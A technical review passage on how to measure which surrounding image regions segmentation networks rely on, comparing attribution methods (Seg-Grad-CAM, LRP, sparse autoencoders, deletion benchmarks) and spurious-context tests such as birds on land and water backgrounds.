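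MiSuRe did much better than Seg-Grad-CAM at that task. For a U-Net on abdominal scans, MiSuRe's regions were about 11 times the size of the organ and reproduced the original segmentation with a Dice score of 0.80. Seg-Grad-CAM's regions were about 254 times the size of the organ but scored only 0.43. Hasany and colleagues suggest that organs need more context than objects in photographs because they resemble the surrounding tissue. However, pruning had lowered MiSuRe's average Dice score below the 0.90 that its first stage requires, so its final regions are only approximately sufficient.

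Another experiment used images in which context was necessary by design. The network had to segment three items of clothing arranged in a triangle and treat all other items as background, so whether an item belonged to the target depended on the positions of others. MiSuRe kept fewer pixels than the three items contained, even though the network needed context, because each item's relevant context was the other two, which were also part of the target. When R covers several objects, a map can therefore hide the dependence of one on another.

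### Differences among twelve architectures

Jiang and colleagues tested networks dating from 2015 to 2025. For seven of them, the table gives the percentage of patches that were helpful, harmful or irrelevant to R. Mamba is a design that processes the image as a sequence, and an MLP is a simple network of fully connected layers.

| Network | Mechanism | Helpful, skin | Harmful, skin | Irrelevant, skin | Irrelevant, retina |
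|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Convolution | 15% | 15% | 71% | 84% |
| Swin-Unet | Attention within windows | 14% | 12% | 74% | 95% |
| SegFormer | Attention | 26% | 30% | 44% | 53% |
| TransUNet | Attention and convolution | 28% | 37% | 35% | 35% |
| VM-UNet | Mamba | 31% | 29% | 40% | 45% |
| UNeXt | MLP and convolution | 36% | 33% | 32% | 34% |
| MCU-RE | Mamba and convolution | 35% | 29% | 35% | 87% |

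A network's broad type does not reliably indicate how much context it uses. Swin-Unet and SegFormer are both transformers, but Swin-Unet computes attention within limited windows, and its output depended on fewer patches than U-Net's did. Context use also varies with the data. For MCU-RE, 35% of patches were irrelevant in skin images and 87% in retinal images, where it relied mainly on nearby pixels, like a convolutional network.

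In skin images, harmful patches were about as common as helpful ones, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that misleading patterns are widespread in segmentation. They add that a patch that harms one region may help another.

A near-even split between helpful and harmful patches could also arise by chance. Suppose the pasted patches only disturb the network slightly, sometimes improving the segmentation of R and sometimes making it worse. Every patch that passes the first pruning step gets an average effect, and if that average is close to zero, its sign is largely random. About half of these patches would then count as helpful and half as harmful, even if none contained useful or misleading context. The effects were mostly small. For skin images, replacing the most helpful patch lowered the Dice score by about 2 to 5 percentage points on average, depending on the network. A map of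 harmful context would be more convincing if each patch's effect kept the same sign with a new set of replacements.

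## Finding which internal features carry the context

Replacing patches shows which areas affect a label, but not which features the network detected there. A patch of treetop might matter because the network has a feature for leaves, for dark edges or for any outline against a bright background. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) make a related criticism of segmentation heatmaps, which often just resemble the predicted mask. In one example, the heatmap for a bus marked the whole bus. To learn more, they traced predictions back through single channels of the network, each of which produces one feature map.

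### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Their method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with a quantity at the output, called relevance, and shares it out backwards through the layers until it reaches the pixels. Each unit j divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

relevance of input i = sum over units j of (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × (relevance of j)

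Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of input i multiplied by the weight that connects it to unit j, and zⱼ is the sum of all the contributions to j.

Suppose a unit that supports the label sky has two inputs. Blue colour contributes 3 and treetops contribute 1, so the unit's value is 4. If the unit's relevance is 2, blue colour receives 3/4 of it, or 1.5, and treetops receive 1/4, or 0.5. The total is still 2, because the rule passes on all the relevance at each layer.

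In this example, the shares match the effect of removing an input. Without the treetops, the unit's value falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The shares are harder to interpret when inputs conflict. If blue colour contributes 3 and treetops contribute −2, the unit's value is 1, and the rule assigns relevances of 6 and −4. Large opposing values make heatmaps noisy. A variant called LRP-z⁺ counts only positive contributions, so blue colour would receive 2 and treetops would receive 0. The heatmap is cleaner, but it no longer shows that the treetops counted against sky.

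### One channel at a time

L-CRP, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, uses LRP to produce a separate heatmap for each channel:

1. Choose a class and give a relevance of 1 to every output pixel where that class has the highest score. All other pixels get 0.
2. Pass the relevance back to a chosen layer and add it up within each channel.
3. Keep the relevance of one channel, set the rest to zero, and continue back to the image.
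4. To interpret the channel, collect the images in which it had the most relevance for the class.

The first step avoids one fault of the sky heatmap, whose score included the sky logit at every tree pixel. Users can also restrict the starting pixels to a smaller region, such as the wheels of a bus or one patch of sky.

For the bus, two of the most relevant channels responded to wheels and to the yellow and black of American school buses. For a horse at a show-jumping event, one channel responded to vertical bars, and its heatmap highlighted the hurdle. An ordinary heatmap could also have highlighted the hurdle, but it would not have shown that the vertical bars were the relevant pattern.

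Dreyer and colleagues tested the rankings by setting channels to zero, starting with the most relevant, and measuring the change in the predicted class's logits. Relevance identified influential channels much better than activation did. In the two segmentation networks, however, the plain gradient did about as well as LRP or better. On DeepLabV3+ it scored 3.66 (higher is better), against 3.24 for the best version of LRP and 2.11 for average activation. The test therefore supports tracing a class's score back to the channels, but it doesn't show that LRP is the best way to do so.

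### The context score

A feature's heatmap can show how much of its evidence comes from outside the object. Dreyer and colleagues define a context score for each feature and class:

C = average over images of (positive relevance outside the object / total positive relevance)

If a feature has a total positive relevance of 10 in an image and 7 of it lies outside the object, that image contributes 0.7 to the feature's score. The score depends on the class, because the same channel can represent the object for one class and its context for another. For example, one channel responded to a wavy texture in the blankets of beds, the feathers of birds and the water around boats.

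To validate the scores, they disturbed the background with noise, grey or random colours and measured how much each feature's relevance changed:

S = average of |R − R′| / (the larger of |R| and |R′|)

R is the feature's relevance in the original image and R′ is its relevance after the change. If the relevance falls from 0.20 to 0.08, the sensitivity is 0.6. Features with a high context score should also have a high sensitivity. For each network, the table gives the correlation between context score and sensitivity, and the typical gap between them (the root mean square difference).

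| Basis of the context score | U-Net | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-CRP heatmap | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Relevance within the channel | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Activation within the channel | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

The correlations differ little between methods, so activations work almost as well as L-CRP for ranking features by their use of context. The main problem with activations is that they overestimate this use. For example, in a picture of several giraffes, a channel for spotted skin was active on all of them, so most of its activation lay outside any one giraffe. L-CRP placed the relevance mainly on the giraffe whose prediction was being explained.

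The correlation was weakest, at 0.55, for the U-Net, the only one of the four models trained on street scenes. For this model, the context scores account for about 30% of the variation in sensitivity. It also segmented poorly, with an mIoU of 35.1%.

Another weakness of the validation is that both measures come from relevance. LRP passes on a fixed total of relevance, so a feature on the object can gain relevance simply because the background features have lost theirs. Its sensitivity then rises even if its activation is unchanged. Measuring the change in the label itself would avoid this.

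Context scores also combine relevance on all the surroundings into one number, so a score for sky would count trees, roofs and lamp posts together. Dividing the relevance by class, as Hoyer and colleagues did with grid saliency, would show how much falls on trees.

### Frisbees, dogs and surfboards

Dreyer and colleagues also tested whether context features affect predictions, using YOLOv6 trained on COCO. They noticed that channels responding to dogs were relevant when the model detected frisbees. When they inpainted the dog out of one photograph, the model missed the frisbee. They then left the photographs unchanged and zeroed three dog channels out of the layer's 512. The frisbee logit fell by about 6% in images with a dog and did not change significantly in images without one.

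The images without dogs serve as a control, and they suggest that switching off these channels does not damage frisbee detection in general. But the effect is small. If the logit were 2 and the model converted each class's logit to a probability separately, a 6% drop would lower the probability from 0.88 to 0.87. The presence of a dog could still change the prediction in borderline cases, such as the missed frisbee.

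In a similar test, switching off person features affected the model's predictions of surfboards more than switching off surfboard features affected its predictions of people. In four photographs, switching off three channels was enough to make the model miss a surfboard. Dreyer and colleagues relate the asymmetry to the training data, where 97% of surfboards appear with a person but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard.

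The asymmetry makes more sense if the model's reliance on a cue depends on how often the cue is available during training. Almost every surfboard comes with a person, so the model can nearly always use people as a cue for surfboards, but it has to recognise most people without a surfboard. The percentages could also suggest the opposite result, because a surfboard makes a person 97% likely, while a person makes a surfboard only 5% likely. The surfboard is therefore much stronger evidence for the person than the reverse. Two pairs of classes are too few to establish that reliance generally depends on availability.

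These interventions support L-CRP as a way to find influential context features. But YOLOv6 is an object detector and does not label pixels, so they are weak evidence about which context features segmentation networks use.

In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) applied related methods to PIDNet, a segmentation network they trained to find floods in drone images. They report that its features mainly correspond to water colours and to floods near vegetation, roads or homes. This suggests that the network encodes a flood's surroundings, but they did not compute context scores or test whether switching off the vegetation features changed the flood labels.

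PIDNet also shows a limit of LRP. Some of its layers multiply a signal by a gate, a value between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal passes. Heydari and colleagues assign all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. For example, a signal of 4 and a gate of 0.5 give an output of 2, but changing the gate to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Information about nearby trees could therefore affect the label by changing the gate, yet receive no relevance through that route.

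### Whether a channel is a concept

L-CRP treats each channel as one concept. Dreyer and colleagues chose this to get the most detailed explanations, but they note that the method could also handle combinations of channels. A single channel can be hard to name. For example, a researcher who saw only the boat images might call the wavy-texture channel "water", although it also responds to blankets and feathers.

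A concept can also be spread over several channels. Suppose channel A is active on trees and clouds, and channel B on trees and grass. Only trees activate both, so the sum of the two activations is a better sign of a tree than either channel alone. Switching off A to remove the trees would also remove information about clouds, so a change in the sky label would not show that the label depended on trees.

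Researchers can instead look for a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of channels. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find one. Researchers mark a concept in a set of images, train a linear classifier to separate activations at the marked positions from those elsewhere, and use the classifier's weights as the concept's direction.

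However, the direction can also encode context from the examples. Schwalbe and colleagues tested more than 50 concepts in seven networks by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. They found that standard concept directions often captured the background as well, and some did worse on road scenes. A tree direction trained on trees against the sky could therefore partly encode sky, so removing it might change the sky label even if the network did not use trees to predict sky.

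Training on varied backgrounds reduced the problem. Schwalbe and colleagues add that any remaining drop may indicate a bias in the network itself. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) reports that concept directions can also depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of negative examples, the images without the concept.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds features without labelled examples. It is a small network that rewrites the activations at each position as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Training minimises:

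loss = (reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of feature values)

The first term preserves the information in the activations, and the second favours using few features at a time. Researchers can then change one feature, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network on them.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) added a linear layer to DINOv2, a vision transformer, to label each image patch with an ADE20K class. In a beach scene, they suppressed a feature for sand at every patch. The labels of the sand patches changed to "earth, ground" or "water", and the other labels hardly changed.

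This is only weak evidence that the labels around the sand did not depend on it. Stevens and colleagues changed the activations just before the final transformer layer, so the sand patches could influence the others in only that layer. Earlier layers had already mixed information across the image. A better test of context would suppress the feature only at the sand patches, much earlier in the network, and compare the labels elsewhere. Stevens and colleagues also present the result as an example in an interactive tool and do not measure it over many images.

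In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Bidgoli (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layers of networks that segment brain tumours. In 100 scans, tumour features made up 28.8% of the feature activity in SegFormer, a transformer, but only 2.8% in a U-Net. Background features dominated in both. Most of each scan is background, and activity at a position does not show that the tumour label depends on it, so these results do not mean that the U-Net identifies tumours mainly from healthy tissue.

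Their interventions are more informative. For each of three patient groups, they took the 60 scans that SegFormer segmented worst and amplified the most active features up to fivefold. This improved segmentation in 60% to 71% of the scans, depending on the group. For adults, the mean Dice score rose from 25.3% to 43.0%. The features that helped mostly encoded background, and amplifying them removed areas wrongly labelled as tumour.

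Background features can change the tumour label, but this does not necessarily show contextual dependence. A feature called "background" may be active inside the false tumour area, where it correctly indicates healthy tissue, so amplifying it there strengthens local evidence. To test for context, Ahmed and colleagues would have to amplify the feature only outside a fixed region R and measure the labels inside R.

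The same problem of location affects correlational studies. In *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) found features for zones of the prostate that were active whether the segmentation succeeded or failed, and a tumour feature that was strongly active mainly when it succeeded. The zone features may supply context, or they may only describe the tissue at their own positions.

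A feature can be most active in one part of an image because of evidence in another. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. One feature, which they called "despair", was most active on a patch of floor, but they used a version of LRP to trace its activity to spilled pills elsewhere in the image. Of the first 100 features they inspected in layer 22, about 14% were active away from the evidence that drove them. Such features were rare in the early layers. A map of a feature's activity can therefore miss context, as a HiResCAM map can.

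### Blocking and copying signals between regions

Transformers allow a more direct test, because researchers can stop one set of patches from attending to another. In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) tried this on language models that also accept images. They trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict each patch's ADE20K class, and chose images with typical confusions, such as ceiling patches labelled as sky.

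When Wu and colleagues blocked attention to the ceiling patches mislabelled as sky, the ceiling labels recovered in earlier layers and the final map had fewer errors. Blocking attention to the correctly labelled ceiling patches made the recovery worse. This shows that patches influence each other's labels, but since both groups of patches were ceiling, much of the influence may have passed between parts of the same surface. Wu and colleagues also chose the images because the model confused classes in them, so the results don't show how common the effect is.

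In a standard language model, each image patch can attend only to earlier ones, and the patches are usually ordered row by row from the top. A patch of sky therefore receives no information from the trees below it in the language model's layers, although the vision encoder may already have combined them. Wu and colleagues found that letting image patches attend in both directions helped patches early in the sequence.

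Activation patching copies a signal from one run of the network into another. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates it with a transformer that classifies sounds from images of their frequencies. To apply it to trees and sky, one could run a segmentation network on a street scene and on the same scene with the trees replaced. Suppose the sky score in R is 0.95 with the trees and 0.88 without them. Copying just one tree feature from the first run into the second might raise the score to 0.93, restoring 0.05 of the 0.07 lost. Copying the feature only at positions outside R would ensure that the effect came from the surroundings.

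### Rules that look away from the target

Some researchers build models whose internal steps are easier to inspect. *SegCompass* (2026) passes its reasoning about an image through sparse features before producing a mask. Wan, Ho and colleagues (2020) report that *SegNBDT*, which replaces a network's final choice among classes with a decision tree, scored 79.0% on Cityscapes, compared with 81.1% for the original network.

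The decision tree reaches a label through a series of choices between groups of classes, and a choice may depend on a class other than the final one. For a pixel on a car, one rule used the road to decide "not road". A heatmap can therefore highlight a neighbouring class because the model is ruling it out. If a rule separated sky from vegetation, its heatmap could highlight a tree for this reason.

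Wan and colleagues also measured how much of the image the network needs to label a pixel correctly. They cropped a square 25 pixels wide around a pixel, ran the network, and widened the square by 25 pixels at a time until the label was correct. On Cityscapes, the average width was 41 pixels for sky, 34 for vegetation, 124 for road and 134 for wall. Given the possible widths, an average of 41 implies that at least two thirds of the sky pixels needed a square no wider than 50 pixels.

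A crop of that size from the middle of the sky contains no trees, so the network can label those pixels correctly without them. A crop near the treetops may include leaves. The network may also label any pale, featureless crop as sky by default, which would understate the context required for pixels that could equally be wall.

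## How to tell whether a context attribution is correct

Two methods can disagree about whether a network needs trees to recognise sky. It may correctly label crops from the middle of the sky, which suggests that it can do without trees, while a heatmap for the sky class is brightest on a tree. Looking more sensible is not a good reason to trust one result over the other, because a heatmap can look sensible without depending on anything the network has learned.

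### Plausible maps from networks that have learned nothing

The standard demonstration comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This removes what the network learned in training, so a map that explains what it learned should change.

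The maps from the popular method Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, even when every layer was random. This method computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had become random, although the ranking of the signed pixel values no longer matched the original.

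In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network cannot have learned what distinguishes a zero from other digits, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit as evidence for the assigned label.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Passing shows that a map depends on the weights and the labels, but not that it highlights the right regions. Grad-CAM also highlighted parts of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues had cut off from the classifier. The sky heatmap comes from a method derived from Grad-CAM, so the tests make it less likely that the bright tree merely reflects edges in the image, but they don't help to choose between the other explanations.

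*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the sanity checks to detectors, but *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed. A likely reason is that in a picture of a single object, almost any map will highlight that object, whether or not the network has learned to recognise it.

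Randomisation also does not establish which layer to explain. Hasany and colleagues consider the usual choice of the bottleneck in a U-Net hard to justify, because other layers are also responsible for the output.

### Scores that assume the evidence is on the object

Many studies replace visual judgement with a localisation score, which measures how well a heatmap matches an annotated object. The pointing game, for example, checks whether the brightest point lies inside the object. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025) scores heatmaps by how much of the object they cover and how much heat falls outside it.

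Using such scores to study context means assuming in advance that the network relies on the foreground. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) warns that a method could do well simply by forcing heat onto the foreground, regardless of what the network uses. But a correct map would score badly if the network relied on the surroundings.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026), a study of brain scans, may contain a real case. It explains a classifier that identifies the type of tumour in a scan. Each explanation's score is the share of heat inside the tumour divided by the tumour's share of the image, so chance would give a score of 1. The method's median score was 4.20 for meningiomas and 1.73 for gliomas, although the two types covered a similar number of cells in the deepest feature map.

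Meningiomas have sharp edges, while gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue and make it swell. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use the swelling, which lies outside the annotated tumour, so a correct map would get a low score. This is plausible, but a map that was less accurate for gliomas would also get a low score. Altering the swollen tissue and checking whether the classification changed would help separate the two explanations.

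### The 2026 benchmark and its measure of leakage

Sakib and colleagues measure how the score changes when pixels are removed, rather than using annotations of what should matter. Their benchmark uses Pascal VOC and the Semantic Boundaries Dataset (SBD), which adds outlines to Pascal photographs. It covers three pretrained networks: an FCN, DeepLabV3 and LRASPP (a light network for mobile devices).

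For each map, they delete the top 20% of attributed pixels inside the target region R, then separately the top 20% outside it. With S(c, R) as the mean probability of the class over R, the two main measures are:

target drop = S(c, R) before − S(c, R) after deleting the top fifth inside R

leakage = (size of the change in S(c, R) after deleting the top fifth outside R) / (size of the change after deleting the top fifth inside R)

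A good map should have a large target drop and little leakage. The benchmark compares Seg-Grad-CAM, Seg-XRes-CAM, a map built by altering one region at a time, and a combined method that Sakib and colleagues call Dual-Evidence Attribution. The combined method merges gradients with the intervention results and gives more weight to places where both agree.

Maps that used interventions had the larger target drops. On SBD, the best and worst averages differed by at least a factor of two. An insertion test, which measures how much of the score the top-rated pixels recover, produced a different ranking:

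| Method | Insertion gain, SBD | Insertion gain, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Seg-Grad-CAM | 0.281 | 0.123 |
| Seg-XRes-CAM | 0.226 | 0.060 |
| Region intervention | 0.097 | 0.031 |
| Dual-Evidence Attribution | 0.114 | 0.074 |

Seg-Grad-CAM ranked first and region intervention last. Sakib and colleagues explain that broad maps score better on insertion even when they are less selective. The gradient methods' lead on SBD is also uncertain, because their gains varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.2.

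The leakage figures varied even more. For Seg-XRes-CAM on Pascal VOC, the average was 0.982, almost entirely because of DeepLabV3, which scored about 2.565 in both of its runs. The FCN scored 0.265 and LRASPP scored 0.116. Sakib and colleagues call this a concentration effect specific to DeepLabV3. It might also mean that DeepLabV3 relies more on context, or that deleting pixels inside the object changed its score very little, which makes any ratio large.

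The leakage measure counts any change in the score inside R after an edit outside R as leakage, but such a change is contextual dependence by definition. The measure's aim is still reasonable, because highlighting an unrelated wall doesn't help someone who wants to know why a network labelled a region as car.

In an invented example, deleting the best pixels inside a patch of sky lowers the patch's score by 0.40, deleting the treetops lowers it by 0.20, and deleting the parked cars has no effect. A map that ranks the treetops highest among the outside pixels has a leakage of 0.20/0.40, or 0.5. A map that ranks the cars highest has a leakage of 0, the best possible value. The first map is therefore rated worse, even though it correctly identifies the context and the second highlights irrelevant pixels.

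The measure also does not account for how much heat lies outside R. The test deletes the top fifth of the outside pixels whether they contain half of the heat or a hundredth of it. If the object covers 10% of the image, this removes 18% of the image. Such a large edit is likely to change the score somewhat, so deleting a random fifth of the surroundings would be a useful baseline.

Sakib and colleagues describe a failure case that raises the same problem. In cluttered scenes, their combined method sometimes highlighted textured areas that often occur with the object, because altering those areas repeatedly changed the score. They treat this highlighting as unwanted, but the network may well be using those areas, unless it is reacting to the edits themselves.

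A measure closer to the stated aim would first alter each outside region and record the effect on R, then check how much heat falls on regions with no effect:

misplaced heat = (heat on outside regions whose alteration does not change S(c, R)) / (all heat outside R)

In the example, a map with all its outside heat on the treetops would score 0, and one with all of it on the cars would score 1. Similarly, the digit benchmark of Hoyer and colleagues counts heat on the background texture as correct when the texture was tied to the digit in training. Nobody knows the right answer for a photograph in advance, so the measure depends on how well the edits reveal it.

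### Why deletion can give the wrong answer

Replacing the trees in a street photograph with a grey patch produces an image unlike those the network was trained on, so its response may be weak evidence of how it uses trees. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, discuss one remedy, remove-and-retrain, which trains a new network on images with the pixels missing. This makes the gaps familiar, but the new network may have learned to rely on other cues. The result therefore shows what a network can predict from the remaining pixels, not how the original network used the missing ones.

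Retraining also makes a second problem worse, because the shape of the gap can give the answer away. Rong and colleagues use the example of a classifier that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution map marks the object, so the test removes it, leaving a gap on the left or the right. The retrained network can read the answer from the gap. Its accuracy stays high, and the good map gets a bad score. In words, their analysis splits the result as follows:

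information left after removal = information in the remaining pixels + information in the shape of the gap − the part of the shape information that the fill conceals

A flat grey fill reveals exactly which pixels are missing, so the last term is zero. Rong and colleagues therefore fill each gap with values estimated from the neighbouring pixels, plus some noise. Their method, ROAD, made the rankings of attribution methods more consistent and, because it needs no retraining, cut computation by 99%. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it for this reason. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that generic processing of an attribution map, such as smoothing, can still affect its score under ROAD, even though smoothing adds no information about the network.

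For trees below a sky, ROAD would have the same drawback as inpainting, because it would spread the sky's colour down into the gap.

A network that has not been retrained can also recognise a deleted object. Wan and colleagues found that after they set an object's pixels to zero, its outline, its sharp edge and the unusual brightness of the gap could still reveal it. They shuffled the object's pixels instead, which keeps the average colour and softens the edge. Shuffling a tree's pixels would destroy the branches but leave a green patch above the street, and the network may use that colour as part of the context.

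Removing one class at a time, even perfectly, can miss context that several classes supply together. For example, trees and roofs both indicate an outdoor scene. Suppose a patch of sky scores 0.95, and the score falls to 0.94 without the trees, 0.93 without the roofs, and 0.55 without either. The separate drops add up to 0.03, but the joint drop is 0.40, so most of the effect appears only when both are removed. On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain notes the same difficulty for retraining tests, where redundant features can be indistinguishable from meaningless ones.

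Redundancy is also one reason deletion and insertion can rank maps differently, as they did in the benchmark. Deletion tests whether the pixels a map highlights are necessary for the label, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient. If trees and roofs can each support the sky label, a map that highlights the trees scores badly on deletion and well on insertion.

*Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) measured the effect of insertion by replacing everything around each brain lesion with a constant value, then restoring the surrounding tissue step by step. The score rose with each added layer and levelled off at 12 to 15 mm of restored tissue. With 7 mm restored, the network correctly segmented all 178 lesions.

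The lesion plus 7 mm of healthy tissue was enough, though the network may not need that tissue in a complete scan. Part of the gain may come from moving the artificial edge away from the lesion, rather than from information in the tissue. Restoring a band of different tissue of similar brightness would test this.

### A test for the sky and the trees

These problems suggest testing the sky heatmap with a set of edits, each of which makes up for a weakness in the others. R is the open sky, excluding a narrow strip along the treetops, where the correct label depends on whether leaves are present. The network and R stay the same for every edit. The result should include the label map as well as the mean sky probability.

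1. Keep the sky and remove the trees, using a neutral fill. This measures whether the trees have any effect, but the network may react to the fill.
2. Replace the trees with buildings of about the same height. The scene still has a believable skyline, so a drop in the score is harder to blame on an odd hole.
3. Move the treetops under a pale wall, high in the picture, and measure the sky score on the wall. If trees are strong evidence for sky, the wall's sky score should rise. Moving another object there shows how much of the rise comes from the pasted edge.
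4. Hide all of the sky, including the strip along the treetops, and keep the trees. Then hide the trees as well. The difference is what the trees contribute when no sky is visible.
5. Alter an equal area elsewhere, at a similar distance from R. This shows how much the score moves after any edit of that size.

The following invented scores show what two networks might do, one that depends mildly on trees and one that depends strongly on them.

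| Edit | Region scored | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sky | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trees removed, neutral fill | Sky | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Trees replaced by buildings | Sky | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Equal area altered elsewhere | Sky | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Sky hidden, trees kept | Sky | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Sky and trees hidden | Sky | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| None | Pale wall | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Treetops moved below the wall | Pale wall | 0.08 | 0.66 |
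| Another object moved below the wall | Pale wall | 0.06 | 0.11 |

In the mild network, replacing the trees with buildings lowers the sky score by 0.02, and altering an equal area elsewhere lowers it by 0.01. A difference this small in one image is weak evidence that the trees matter, though it could be reliable if it appeared across several hundred images. Hiding the sky lowers the score by 0.80, so the network labels the sky mainly from the sky's own pixels, though the trees may have some effect.

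In the strong network, the same replacement lowers the sky score by 0.55, compared with 0.02 for the control edit and 0.24 for hiding the sky itself. With the sky hidden, the trees raise the score from 0.14 to 0.71, which is enough to produce the label. They also raise the wall's sky score from 0.08 to 0.66, while another object in the same place raises it only to 0.11. "Sky is predicted from trees" would be a fair description of this network.

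Real results may fit neither column. If replacing the trees with a neutral fill lowered the score to 0.60 but replacing them with buildings left it at 0.94, the network would probably need some kind of skyline, or be disrupted by the fill itself, and trees in particular would not matter. If removing the trees changed nothing, but the hidden sky scored 0.70 with the trees in place, the trees would be sufficient for the prediction but not necessary.

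Replacing trees with buildings can hide a network's reliance on trees, because buildings can also be evidence for sky. A network trained on many images of sky above roofs might give the patch as high a sky score with buildings as with trees, even if it used both. Repeating the test with something that rarely touches the sky, such as an indoor wall, would reveal this, though the picture would be less realistic. Removing both trees and buildings would also help.

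The same edits can test the heatmap. For each image, one would compute a Seg-Grad-CAM map with M set to R, add up the heat on the trees, and compare the total with the measured effect of replacing them. If the map is informative, images with more heat on the trees should show larger drops in the sky score. If the map highlights the trees but replacing them changes nothing, that would mean either that the heat is misplaced or that other context makes up for the missing trees. The joint removal would help to distinguish these two cases.

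## When learned context misleads the network

A network can reasonably rely heavily on trees to label sky, because the bright area above the treetops is sky in most outdoor photographs. A cue is spurious if it predicts a label in the training data but not in images that break the usual pairing.

When an image shows open sky above a row of trees, it matches the pairing the network learned. In the earlier calculation, treetops raised the sky probability of a pale patch from 0.55 to 0.92, and here that increase is correct because the patch is sky.

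Learned context can mislead the network when a pale wall stands behind a hedge. The wall looks like pale sky, so its label would be uncertain without the hedge. But the hedge may look like treetops, and a network that has learned to associate trees with sky could again give sky a probability of about 0.92, this time wrongly.

A lake that reflects trees and sky is a harder case, because the reflected sky looks like sky and borders what look like treetops, yet its correct label is water. Ignoring the trees would not help much, because in the same calculation a blue patch with clouds scored 0.76 for sky even when it was above furniture. The network needs more context, such as the shoreline or the real trees above the shoreline.

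An average score can hide these errors. If walls make up 1% of the pale patches above leaves in a test set, a network that labels every such patch as sky is right 99% of the time. Testing for a spurious cue therefore requires images in which the cue often appears without the class it usually accompanies.

### Birds on land and water

Achara and colleagues built such tests from their composite pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds, and from COCO photographs of cats or dogs, indoors or outdoors. For each pair of animals, they made two training sets of almost the same size. In one, the association between animal and setting is 50%, so each animal appears equally often in both settings. In the other, it is 95%. For the birds, the 95% set has 1,167 landbirds on land and 1,167 waterbirds on water, but only 62 of each on the other background. The test sets contain all four combinations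 of animal and setting in equal numbers, with 642 images of each for the birds and 125 for the cats and dogs.

Some associations in COCO are close to 95%. Achara and colleagues sorted its photographs into indoor and outdoor by adding up the areas of indoor and outdoor classes, and left out unclear cases. Of the remaining photographs, about 94% of those with cats were indoors and about 94% of those with dogs were outdoors. They also checked 200 images by eye, and the automatic label was right in 196 of the 198 clear cases.

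They trained U-Nets with either a convolutional encoder, ResNet-50, or a transformer encoder, MiT-B2. Each network learned in one of four ways. Two used ordinary losses, either cross-entropy alone or cross-entropy combined with a loss based on the Dice score. The other two could in principle weaken the link between animal and setting:

- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight to whichever of the four combinations has the highest loss, such as landbirds on water.
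- Background CutMix alters only the background, in the style of a method that pastes pieces of one image into another. The animal and its label stay the same.

### Correct, flipped and missed pixels

A network can outline an animal correctly and give it the name of the other animal, as in the case of the cow labelled as a horse. Achara and colleagues call this a label flip. To measure it, they divide the pixels that truly belong to an animal into three shares, which add up to 1:

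correct = (animal pixels with the right animal's label) / (all animal pixels)

flipped = (animal pixels with the other animal's label) / (all animal pixels)

missed = (animal pixels labelled as background) / (all animal pixels)

IoU alone does not separate flips from misses. Suppose a test set has 1,000 landbird pixels and 1,000 waterbird pixels, and a network gets 126 of each wrong but makes no errors in the background. If it misses those 126, labelling them as background, the IoU of each class is 874/1,000, or 0.87. If it flips them, labelling them as the other bird, each class also gains 126 wrong pixels and its IoU drops to 874/1,126, or 0.78, even though the network has labelled every bird pixel as a bird.

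With ResNet-50 and cross-entropy, raising the association between bird and background from 50% to 95% increased flips on the bird images from 5.7% to 12.6%, averaged over all four combinations of bird and background. Misses rose only from 2.6% to 4.0%. If flips had stayed at 5.7% for birds on their usual background, they would have had to reach about 19.5% on the unusual one to produce the 12.6% average.

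The table gives the share of flipped pixels for every combination of encoder and training method.

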